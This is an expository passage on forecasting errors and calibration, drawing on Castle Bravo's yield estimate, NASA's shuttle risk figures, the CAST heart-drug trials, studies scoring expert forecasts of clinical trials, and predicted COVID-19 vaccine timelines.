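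A rough calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. Clarkson and Graves assumed that the radioactivity of the debris was proportional to the yield. On that assumption alone, a 6-megaton explosion would have given the people of Rongelap 40 to 52 roentgens. That is less than half of what they received, but more than twice the 20 roentgens the task force used as its threshold when it considered Ailuk. The dose might have been lower still, because a smaller cloud would have dropped less of its debris so far to the side.

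Neither error would have harmed the islanders if they had been evacuated. Before Mike, the task force had moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. For Bravo and the tests that followed it, planners under pressure to save money decided to avoid evacuations because observers had found so little fallout from Mike. The device was ready by 27 February, and the winds were somewhat better on that day and the next, but the commander had orders not to fire before March. Wellerstein calls the disaster "utterly avoidable" despite the uncertainty about yield and weather, and the decision not to evacuate supports his judgment in the islanders' case.

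### Whether anyone could have found the errors beforehand

The evidence from Mike was much weaker than the planners supposed. They could account for only about 5% of its debris and took this as a sign that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. But the wind had carried most of the fallout north over open sea, and, as Wellerstein points out, the monitors had mapped only the small part that went the other way. After Bravo, oceanographers quickly worked out how to map fallout at sea from water samples, and used the method on a 13.5-megaton test that May. A similar survey in 1952 might well have shown where Mike's debris had gone. In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, warned of possible fallout from its top, but the task force treated the matter as academic.

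Small tests did not help forecasters predict Bravo's fallout. Months before Bravo, naval scientists scaled up the results of a Nevada test, and their map showed the inhabited atolls far from any hazard. Norair Lulejian, an air force officer, nevertheless claimed afterwards that such a calculation would have shown the danger and stopped Bravo. The Nevada explosion had a yield of 1.1 kilotons, so the scientists were extrapolating by a factor of almost 14,000, and from dry desert soil to wet coral. An explosion that small doesn't lift coarse debris into the stratosphere, so it could not show where the debris from a much larger one would fall.

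The lithium error was different, because whether a nucleus reacts with a neutron does not depend on the size of the bomb. In principle, a laboratory measurement or a smaller test with the same fuel could have revealed the error, if somebody had thought to look. The historian Lorna Arnold wrote in *Britain and the H-Bomb* that the designers had ignored lithium-7, realized their mistake at the last minute and sent a warning that arrived too late. When a reader quoted this to Wellerstein, he doubted that "ignored" could be right. As he understood it, the designers had been unsure how well lithium-7 would burn, and had already planned a test that relied on it, though without high hopes.

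If the designers never considered that lithium-7 might react, they could not have assigned a probability to it. If they considered it and were unsure, they should have given two yield estimates, one for each possibility, and their upper limit should have covered the case in which it reacted.

Even a forecaster who had never thought of lithium-7 could have stated a wider range. Before Mike, the designers expected 10 megatons, with an outside possibility of 50, or five times the central estimate. Bravo used a fuel that the United States had never tested in a hydrogen bomb, yet the upper limit in the Los Alamos telegram was less than twice the best estimate. Applying Mike's ratio would have given a limit of about 30 megatons. In the same telegram, the laboratory used another method for a device with a best estimate of 4 megatons, which it called extremely uncertain. It chose a high value of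 15 megatons because the device contained enough material to make that yield possible. To use this method, a forecaster needs to know how much energy the materials could release if more of them reacted than expected, but not which reactions will occur.

In February 1954, an honest forecast might have been "about 6 megatons, but 20 cannot be ruled out". That would have been less useful to anyone who needed a precise yield, and acting on it would have meant paying to move people who might have turned out to be safe. Nobody can calculate the effect of a cause they have not thought of, so the size of the extra margin would still have been a matter of judgement, as it is for any new design, including the Space Shuttle two decades later.

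## The Space Shuttle: estimates of the chance of losing a crew

NASA, the American space agency, flew the Space Shuttle from 1981 to 2011. It needed to forecast the shuttle's reliability because the craft was reusable and carried people. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that people working on the shuttle had given estimates of the chance of such a loss ranging from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight.

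### The estimates side by side

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, examined this disagreement in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. Working engineers gave the figures near 1 in 100, and management gave those near 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

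Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had calculated a base rate from nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's two boosters. Of these, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Since the failure of either booster could destroy the shuttle, the risk per shuttle flight from the boosters was roughly double these rates.

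Engineers disagreed with one another about the chance that a shuttle main engine would fail. Those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers at its Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. Feynman made a rough estimate from the engines' record. They had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously some 16 times, with only three of the failures in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so his guess implies roughly a 1 in 500 chance of failure per engine on each mission.

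After Challenger, NASA commissioned a new study, which put the chance of losing a shuttle between launch and the release of its cargo at 1 in 78, give or take a factor of two, according to *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), an investigation by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Much later, NASA's safety office in Houston used three decades of experience to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. Its estimates were 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen, according to a Florida Today report that Pearlman (2011) quotes in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*.

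If each flight has the same chance p of ending in a loss, the chance of at least one loss in n flights is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for 25 flights, with the formula adjusted for the retrospective, in which p changes.

| Estimate | Chance of a loss per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Management, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | about 1 in 100 | 22% |
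| Two boosters, each failing once in 50 flights | about 1 in 25 | 64% |
| Two boosters, each failing once in 25 flights | about 1 in 13 | 87% |
| Study after Challenger | 1 in 78 | 28% |
| NASA's retrospective, 2011 | 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | 94% |

Management's estimate of the risk was so low that a single loss was strong evidence against it. A loss within 25 flights was nearly 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under management's.

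### Where 1 in 100,000 came from

NASA had not wanted to produce such a number, but government rules required a risk estimate for its planned launch of Galileo, a plutonium-powered probe bound for Jupiter. The contractor that made the first study noted that other solid rockets had failed between once in 59 launches and once in 34. According to IEEE Spectrum, the committee overseeing the contract decided to assume 1 in 1,000 for each booster instead, and to consider 1 in 10,000 as well, arguing that the old data included outdated motors. In 1983 a second contractor, working for the US Air Force, complained that the first study had disregarded its own data and assigned risk levels arbitrarily. The second contractor put the boosters' failure rate at around 1 in 100.

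In their own 1985 analysis, staff at NASA's Johnson Space Center gave a fracture in the booster's case or joints a rating that corresponded to 1 in 100,000. The rating covered only that kind of failure, so the chance of losing a shuttle from any cause had to be higher. A similar failure destroyed Challenger a year later. Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a congressional committee that 1 in 1,000 was probably a little pessimistic. He put the risk at 1 in 100,000, adding "and that is our design objective", which means he was using a target as a forecast.

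Accounts of management's figure differ. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's director of shuttle operations, recalled the earlier estimate as 1 in 10,000. Even at that rate, the chance of a loss in 25 flights would have been only 0.25%.

NASA needed a low estimate of the risk because President Nixon, Congress and the government's budget office all doubted that the shuttle was worth its cost. It presented the shuttle as a cheap and routine craft, about as safe as an airliner. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) reports that NASA's head first promised sixty flights a year. Feynman thought that managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding, or might have sincerely believed their figure of 1 in 100,000. If they exaggerated, the figure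 was never an honest forecast, and the same may be true of Rutherford's "moonshine". Silveira's testimony doesn't settle whether the managers believed their figure, because he still had the Galileo launch to defend.

NASA also lacked the means to correct the number. During the Apollo programme, General Electric calculated that the chance of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home was below 5%. NASA's administrator feared the public's reaction to this figure and ended the work. The agency then relied on lists of possible failures, ranked by severity but not by likelihood. It kept little of the data needed for a numerical estimate, and did not even record how long individual components had been running.

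The engineers who distrusted such calculations had some reason to, because a 5% chance of success is hard to reconcile with six successful landings in seven attempts. Jones argues that Apollo did better than forecast because awareness of the danger made everyone obsessively careful. If so, the forecast helped prevent the failures it predicted. But the estimate could also have been too pessimistic because the model was crude. In either case, NASA responded to a doubtful estimate by giving up numerical estimates of risk.

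### How probabilistic risk assessment works

The method NASA had abandoned is called probabilistic risk assessment. A NASA presentation, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, defines it by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The analyst lists every path to disaster, estimates the probability of each, and combines the probabilities.

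A path may require several failures. A valve that sticks once in 100 flights and a backup that sticks once in 50 will both stick once in 5,000 flights if their failures are independent. But if cold weather stiffens both valves, they will tend to fail together, and the true figure could be close to 1 in 100. Challenger's failed joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, one behind the other, and hot gas burned through both. The launch was the coldest of the programme so far, and the commission learned that earlier damage to the seals had been worse at low temperatures.

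To combine the paths, the analyst multiplies together the chances of escaping each one:

Chance of loss = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

NASA's retrospective gives a real example, which Matsumura, Haftka and Kim reprint in *Effectiveness of Accident Investigations of the Space Shuttle for Safety Improvement*. For Challenger's last flight, its largest risks were:

- debris striking the heat shield during the climb, 1 in 22
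- a booster failing, 1 in 25
- a meteoroid or a piece of space junk striking the shuttle in orbit, 1 in 190
- a main engine failing catastrophically, 1 in 190

Six smaller risks add up to about 1 in 275. Combining all ten gives 1 in 10.4.

Suppose an analyst in 1986 had left debris off the list and put the risk from the boosters at 1 in 1,500, the retrospective's figure for them after their redesign. The same formula would have given about 1 in 68. The arithmetic would have been just as sound, but the answer would not have shown that the analyst had omitted one of the two largest risks and greatly underestimated the other. The Castle Bravo designers' calculation had the same weakness.

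### Risks that nobody has listed

A second shuttle, Columbia, broke up while returning to Earth in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank soon after launch and punctured the wing. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), a paper NASA funded, uses both accidents to show what risk assessments tend to miss. The foam wasn't designed to interact with the wing, so an analyst who traces how the parts are meant to work together may miss the connection. Tests of separate parts won't reveal it either. Tests of the whole vehicle might, but they cost too much to repeat hundreds of times.

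Estimates also omit some risks because analysts concentrate on hardware. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, reviewed more than fifty failures and other major incidents, mostly in spaceflight, and traced most of them to human mistakes. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had entered a zero instead of a one in the flight software and nobody caught it. The reviewers chose and classified the cases themselves, so their review is not a reliable measure of the share caused by human error. It does show why component failure rates alone leave out part of the risk.

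Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much risk such lists leave out. In the retrospective model, they replaced the values for debris and booster failure with much lower ones, as if neither accident had happened. They calculated that the actual risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. They also compared failure rates over time for the early flights of other rockets. The total risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in great haste, and about three times for the American Atlas. The two were roughly equal for Delta, because its designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches.

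They therefore recommend adding a margin to the calculated risk of any new system. For a design with new technology, a tight schedule and hierarchical management, the margin should be about four times the calculated risk, so a calculated chance of 1 in 500 would become 1 in 100. They suggest a margin of up to nine times for extreme haste, and would drop the margin only after at least 125 uses, once the failure rate has levelled off. This method is about as rough as widening Castle Bravo's range by using the ratio for an earlier bomb. They based the multipliers on a handful of programmes, and classified each programme's management knowing how often its rockets had failed. But a rough margin is better than none, because leaving it out assumes that the list is complete.

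This evidence also weakens a claim by Harry Jones of NASA in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (2021). He calls the decision to stop calculating risk the ultimate cause of both shuttle disasters. Calculating risk might well have revealed the danger from the boosters, since the 1983 study did so from their record alone, but it would have been less likely to reveal the danger from the foam. NASA resumed risk assessment after Challenger, and a limited assessment in 1998 put the chance of a loss at 1 in 234. The retrospective puts it at 1 in 21 for a flight in January 1998. According to *Debris is Shuttle's Biggest Threat*, from Space.com, no shuttle assessment before 2003 included space junk, which then turned out to make up about half of the total estimated risk.

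### How damaged seals became evidence of safety

Managers had seen warnings about the boosters. The O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the joints, and the design allowed for no erosion, yet on several flights gas had eroded the rings or blown past them. Before Challenger's last flight, officials considered one ring that had eroded to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so the officials concluded they had "a safety factor of three".

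Feynman objected that this misused the term "safety factor." If a new bridge carries its expected load but a crack runs a third of the way through a beam, the safety factor is not three, because the design has already failed. Nobody understood why erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one. NASA predicted erosion with a formula made by fitting a curve to scattered data on a similar material, and some of the data points were twice the value on the curve.

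Earlier safe returns with damaged seals were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, though officials also relied on them. If damaged seals gave each flight a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, five such flights in a row would still all return safely 59% of the time. The shuttle's whole record was nearly as weak as evidence. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. That was almost certain to happen if the risk per flight was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, and had a 79% chance of happening if the risk was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, so the record favoured management's estimate by less than 1.3 to one. The seal damage was much stronger evidence about the risk, because it showed that the joint did not work as its designers believed.

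The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the "normalization of deviance". In her account, as Jones summarizes it, ambitious goals and scarce money turned Apollo's safety culture into a "culture of production", in which efficiency and following rules mattered more than solving problems. Managers could then come to see damaged seals as normal without anyone deciding to be reckless. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia, 17 years after Challenger, reached a similar conclusion and listed reliance on past success among the causes.

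The same thing happened with the main engines. Officials originally approved an engine for only half as long as two test engines had run without failing. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, they set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. Yet Feynman found no such drift in the flight software. A separate team, whose job was to prove the programmers wrong, tested each new version as a hostile customer would and treated any error as serious. The programmers worked for the same agency under the same budget, so pressure from above cannot fully explain the drift in the engine standards.

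### The retrospective and the actual record

NASA's retrospective is also a model, built by analysts who knew how both shuttles had been lost. At its rates, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights was 9 × 1/9 + 16 × 1/10 = 2.6, but there was only one. The chance of one or none was about 25%, so the result neither contradicts the model nor strongly supports it. Matsumura and colleagues calculate that a risk of 1 in 10.4 per flight implied a 91% chance of an accident before the 25th flight, and they suspect that the retrospective overstates the risk. The version they reprint starts slightly lower, at 1 in 12 for the first flight. If each rate in that version held until the next one listed, the expected number of losses over the whole programme was about five, and the chance of two or fewer was about 10%.

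The model's account of how the risk changed depends less on the exact level of risk. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk hardly fell in the first 25 flights and fell significantly only after major events such as the two accidents, when NASA could see what to fix. In the 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, which led to more debris strikes and, by the model's estimate, raised the total risk by about 80%.

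John Shannon, who managed the shuttle programme in 2011, said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time". That is a fair defence for the foam but a poor one for the boosters, because NASA could have made Ullian's count of past failures before the first launch. The count used no data from the shuttle's own flights. Feynman's rate for mature solid rockets, doubled for two boosters, gives 1 in 25, which is also the retrospective's figure. One booster loss in 25 flights gives the same rate, so the match is not independent confirmation.

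The shuttle flew 135 missions, and NASA lost the shuttle and crew on two of them, or about 1 in 68. With so few losses, the average risk per flight could plausibly have been from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 20, a range that includes the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million.

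## Heart drugs, cancer trials and COVID-19 vaccines: forecasts in medicine

A doctor who prescribes a drug is making an effect forecast, namely that the patient will do better with the drug than without it. Medical researchers can check such forecasts unusually well by running randomized trials, which assign patients by chance to either the drug or a placebo, an inactive substitute. If the groups are large, the drug should be the only important difference between them. Such trials have overturned forecasts that most of a profession shared. They also let researchers score experts on many forecasts instead of judging them by one famous mistake.

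### The heart drugs that made deaths more common

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that fall out of step with the regular rhythm. In the 1980s, many cardiologists reasoned as follows:

1. Heart-attack survivors with many extra beats are unusually likely to die suddenly, when the heart's electrical rhythm breaks down.
2. Drugs called anti-arrhythmics suppress the extra beats.
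3. The drugs will therefore prevent sudden deaths.

The first two statements were true. Doctors used the extra beats as a surrogate measure for the risk of death, and assumed that reducing the beats would reduce the risk. The cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions on this reasoning. A few sceptics wanted a trial, but many colleagues thought it would be unethical because it seemed obvious that the drugs worked.

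The sceptics prevailed, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987. It enrolled heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms from them. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave the patients one or more of three drugs to see whether the extra beats went away. This worked in 75% of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989, and the researchers randomly assigned only those patients to the drug that had worked or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had already improved on the surrogate measure, so CAST tested the third statement on its own.

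The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. In the final analysis, which NEJM Journal Watch summarizes, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, a difference of about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. If the drugs had made no difference, the chance of a gap this large would have been less than one in a thousand.

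### Why the surrogate improved and the patients died

A measure can predict an outcome without causing it. Smokers often have yellow-stained fingers, so stained fingers predict lung cancer, but cleaning them doesn't lower the risk. The extra beats may likewise have been partly a sign of damage from the heart attack, in which case suppressing them would have done little good.

That could explain why the drugs failed to help, but not why they killed people. A drug can also affect the outcome in a way that the surrogate does not measure. Anti-arrhythmics alter the electrical behaviour of the whole heart, and can provoke dangerous rhythms while suppressing extra beats. In CAST's preliminary results, non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from abnormal rhythms were together 3.6 times as common on the drugs as on placebo. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*,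 a 2025 review, attributes the excess deaths to scarring and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the drug and placebo groups had similar numbers of rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply, but these were more often fatal on the drugs.

The cardiologists' reasoning therefore left out a mechanism they could have anticipated. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to dangerous rhythms, particularly in patients with heart disease. Doctors may have assumed that this harm was small compared with the benefit. But 3.5% of the placebo group died over those ten months, so a drug could have saved at most 3.5 patients in a hundred. A drug that prevented all of those deaths but killed four other patients in a hundred would have done more harm than good.

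The researchers continued testing the third drug, moricizine, in a second trial and looked for patients more likely to have serious rhythm problems, who in theory had more to gain. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they stopped this trial early too, because too many patients on the drug died of heart problems in the first two weeks and there was little chance of a long-term benefit. This result made it much less likely that encainide and flecainide were unlucky exceptions.

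Lauer points out that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also prevent strokes and heart attacks, so surrogates do not always mislead. Researchers use them because trials that measure deaths take longer, cost more and need more patients. But anyone who relies on a surrogate, whether a laboratory test or an AI benchmark, needs separate evidence that improving it improves the outcome. Regulators still sometimes act without that evidence. *The Neuroimmunology of Multiple Sclerosis* describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 because it reduced a protein in the brain, although the drug had no significant effect on symptoms.

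Trials have also surprised cardiologists in the other direction. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, a review of drug safety, says that beta-blockers, which slow the heart, came into wide use for heart failure because of unexpected trial results.

*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a dispute among philosophers of medicine about what went wrong before CAST. In the usual account, presented by Jeremy Howick, CAST shows that doctors should trust trial statistics over reasoning about how the body works. Bennett Holman replies that this leaves out the drug companies, whose money and interests shaped what doctors believed, and that the case is therefore poor evidence against such reasoning. The two explanations are compatible, since the companies' promotion succeeded partly because the reasoning was plausible. If Holman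 is right, however, cardiologists' confidence in the 1980s came partly from marketing, which makes it a less reliable guide to how well they forecast when nobody is trying to persuade them.

Doctors then used CAST itself to forecast that flecainide would be dangerous for other heart patients. The preliminary report had warned that nobody knew whether the results applied to other kinds of patient, but guidelines went on to discourage the drug in people with many other forms of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review from 2026, objects that CAST had tested only patients who had had a heart attack within the previous two years. This is the problem of choosing a reference class, since CAST is strong evidence about patients like those it enrolled but cannot by itself show how far the danger extends to others.

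### Cancer specialists forecast trials before the results

Measuring how often doctors misjudge treatments requires forecasts for more than one trial. Jonathan Kimmelman, a medical ethicist at McGill University in Montreal, and his colleagues asked experts for probabilities while trials were still running, then scored the answers once the results arrived. In most of this work, a trial counts as positive if the new treatment does significantly better on the main outcome the researchers chose in advance.

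Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues (2021), in *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, asked 137 lung, colorectal and genitourinary cancer specialists to forecast five trials each in their own specialty. The oncologists' average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.29. Picking probabilities at random would have scored 0.33, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. A simple formula based on past success rates scored 0.19.

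The oncologists judged the overall success rate fairly well, giving the trials a 34% chance on average when 40% were positive. If they had all forecast 34% for every trial, they would have scored about 0.24. But they gave some trials much higher chances than others, and these differences were almost unrelated to the results. The researchers measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive trial received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-positive one. The oncologists' AUC was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

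Pooling the oncologists' forecasts improved the Brier score to 0.25, but pooling can improve the score even when the group knows no more than its members. Suppose one forecaster says 20% and another says 80%. Whatever happens, one of them scores 0.04 and the other 0.64, an average of 0.34. Their pooled forecast is 50%, which scores 0.25. The score improves because averaging cancels their disagreement, even though a forecast of 50% gives no indication of whether the event will happen. The oncologists' pooled forecasts had an AUC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, but there were so few trials that this could easily be due to chance.

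A second group of cancer specialists did better. Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, recruited 148 experts on breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma, and randomly assigned some to a short training module, in which they forecast the results of five recently finished trials and learned how accurate they had been. Everyone then forecast trials that were still running. The training made no clear difference: the average Brier score was 0.21 for the trained group and 0.22 for the rest. Both groups scored better than they would have by answering 50% every time, and their AUCs were 0.73 and 0.70, which surprised the researchers.

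These results do not show that oncologists in general cannot forecast trials. The outcomes of the treatments that Doussau and colleagues chose may have been easier to predict, or chance may account for much of the gap. Their experts made 1,217 forecasts, but of only 25 trials, so a few unexpected results could have changed the scores considerably. Five rounds of feedback may also be too few to teach forecasters much. In a field where about 40% of trials succeed, a forecaster who sees two successes in five learns almost nothing about which trials are more likely to succeed.

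Neurologists had similar trouble. *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* (2020) asked 71 of them to forecast patients' outcomes in three trials, on stroke, multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement). The study scored their pooled forecasts against a noncommittal one, using a version of the Brier score for outcomes with several ordered levels. The experts did much worse on stroke, at 0.340 against 0.185, and about equally well on the other two. Only 18% of them individually beat the noncommittal forecast. They also gave ranges that they were 95% sure would contain the result, but only 44% of the experts gave ranges that did. Three trials are too few to show how well neurologists forecast in general, but ranges that miss so often suggest the same overconfidence as the yield estimate for Castle Bravo.

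### Investigators forecast their own trials

Principal investigators, the scientists who run clinical trials, can be too optimistic about their own trials, even though they should know more about them than anyone else. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked investigators to forecast how their own trials would turn out. On average, the investigators gave a 60% chance of a positive result, a 79% chance of recruiting all the planned patients and a 72% chance of finishing on time. The actual rates were 43%, 43% and 13%.

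The table sets these forecasts beside those of the cancer specialists. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 in every row.

| Forecasters | Event | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 oncologists, individually | Positive result | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| The same oncologists, pooled | Positive result | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Breast and blood cancer experts, untrained | Positive result | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Breast and blood cancer experts, trained | Positive result | 0.21 | 0.73 |
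| Investigators, own trial | Positive result | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Investigators, own trial | Full recruitment | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Investigators, own trial | Finishing on time | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The investigators had the highest AUC in the table for predicting whether their treatment would work, but they were so optimistic that they scored no better than if they had forecast 50% every time. Like Brier's rain forecasters, they had some discrimination but poor calibration, so their forecasts would have been useful to a reader who lowered them all.

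Their forecasts of timing are harder to defend. In a much larger set of trials, 27% finished on time. An investigator who ignored everything about her own trial and gave it a 27% chance of finishing on time would have scored about 0.14, far better than the investigators' actual 0.52. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take.

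Some of this optimism may not have been sincere. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues suggest that investigators may have wanted to project confidence, which may also explain NASA's claims about the shuttle. Only 17% of the investigators they approached replied, and nobody paid them for accuracy. But some investigators seem to have misunderstood how likely a positive result was. Researchers often plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit they hope for, if it is real. Since it may not be, investigators should rarely put the chance of a positive result above 80%, but 22% of those who replied put it at 90% or more.

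### How much signal the forecasts contain

In *Predicting clinical trial results*, Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin (2023) reviewed five of these studies and concluded that an individual expert's forecast is often uninformative. But they found that forecasts often contain some "signal" about which trials will succeed, particularly when several are combined. The AUCs for the breast and blood cancer experts and for the investigators support the claim of a signal. The evidence that combining helps is weaker, because the pooled forecasts of the 137 oncologists and the neurologists showed little or no skill. Pooling reduces the effect of wild individual guesses, but it can't add information that none of the forecasters has.

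Trial results are also especially hard to forecast, because ethics committees approve a randomized trial only if the medical community is unsure which treatment is better. A doctor who can't forecast them may still forecast ordinary cases well. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, oncologists estimated how long each of 102 patients with incurable cancer would live. They gave a time that half of similar patients would outlive, and cutoffs for the tenth who would die soonest and the tenth who would live longest. Half the patients lived at least as long as the middle estimate, 10% died before the lower cutoff, and 17% outlived the upper one. The forecasts were imprecise but well calibrated. Oncologists see many dying patients and learn how long each one lived, but they have no such record for a new treatment.

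### When experts expected a COVID-19 vaccine

In 2020 many experts were too pessimistic about COVID-19 vaccines. In August 2020, *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2* listed development times of 15 years for the rotavirus and human papillomavirus vaccines and 28 years for the influenza vaccine, and called a target of 12 to 18 months "highly optimistic". *A Revisit to the Research Updates of Drugs, Vaccines, and Bioinformatics Approaches* cites a New York Times estimate that a vaccine would arrive in 2036, allowing for academic research, trials, factory building and approval. *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19* reports an international survey in which 23% of physicians thought there would never be a useful vaccine.

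Vaccine specialists were more hopeful. For *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 28 of them in late June and early July 2020, asking each for the earliest, most likely and latest dates for three milestones. The table compares the group's typical answers, as listed in McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*, with what happened.

| Milestone in the US or Canada | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | Actual |
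|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trial with at least 5,000 people reports results | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | 9 November 2020 |
| People at highest risk can get a vaccine | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | Mid-December 2020 |
| The general public can get a vaccine | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | Late spring 2021 |

The November date is when Pfizer announced preliminary results showing 90% efficacy, according to *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. The other two dates come from *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022), which concluded that its experts had been "overly pessimistic". Every milestone came before the group's typical "soonest" date. This is weaker evidence against the experts than three separate failures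 would be, because an early trial result also brings the later steps forward. The survey also didn't specify how unlikely a "soonest" date had to be, so nobody can calculate how surprised the experts should have been.

The size of the error depends on which event the forecast is compared with. The FDA authorized the Pfizer vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020 (*An analysis of the waning effect of COVID-19 vaccinations*), but most people could not get a dose for months. The headline of the university's announcement about the survey (Kish, 2020, *McGill-CMU Study*) described a vaccine as unlikely until the autumn of 2021, without mentioning the general public. Anyone who compares that headline with the December authorization will conclude that the experts were wrong by nine or ten months. Their date referred to general availability, and they were wrong about that by four or five months.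 Even that figure depends on the country, because Canada was about two months behind the United States.

Other forecasts made in 2020 varied in accuracy. *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas et al., 2020) reports a common expert estimate that a vaccine could reach the market in 12 to 18 months, which was close. American officials expected one for the public in early 2021, which was a little too soon but nearer than the experts' best guess. President Trump said the country could have a vaccine before the election on 3 November, according to CTV News' *COVID-19 vaccine for general public unlikely before fall 2021*, but even authorization came five weeks after the election. *Cardiovascular Complications Associated with COVID-19 and Potential Therapeutic Strategies* records that the University of Oxford and AstraZeneca, whose vaccine was still in trials, expected to produce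 30 million doses for Britain by September 2020.

Ordinary people did about as well as the experts. In surveys that Kane and colleagues ran at the same time, the typical American expected a vaccine for the public in August 2021 and the typical Canadian in September. The public's answers varied far more than the experts' did, so relying on one member of the public would have been much riskier than relying on one expert.

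Forecasters who gave probabilities for authorization had mixed results. In October 2020, *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020) used interviews with experts to build a model that gave a 50% chance of approval by a strict regulator by the end of April 2021. Emergency authorization, which has a lower standard than full approval, came within about two months. *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* combined forecasts from vaccine experts and trained forecasters. It reports that the pooled forecast was accurate about when the FDA would approve a vaccine and consistently more accurate than the typical individual forecaster.

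### What broke the historical pattern

Past vaccines were a poor reference class because researchers in 2020 could build on earlier work. *An Overview of Vaccines against SARS-CoV-2 in the COVID-19 Pandemic Era* credits advances in genetic engineering and messenger RNA, which gives cells instructions for making a viral protein, along with knowledge from outbreaks of related coronaviruses. According to *Pandemic preparedness and response*, the first approvals came within 326 days of Chinese scientists publishing the new virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. That count excludes the years of earlier work.

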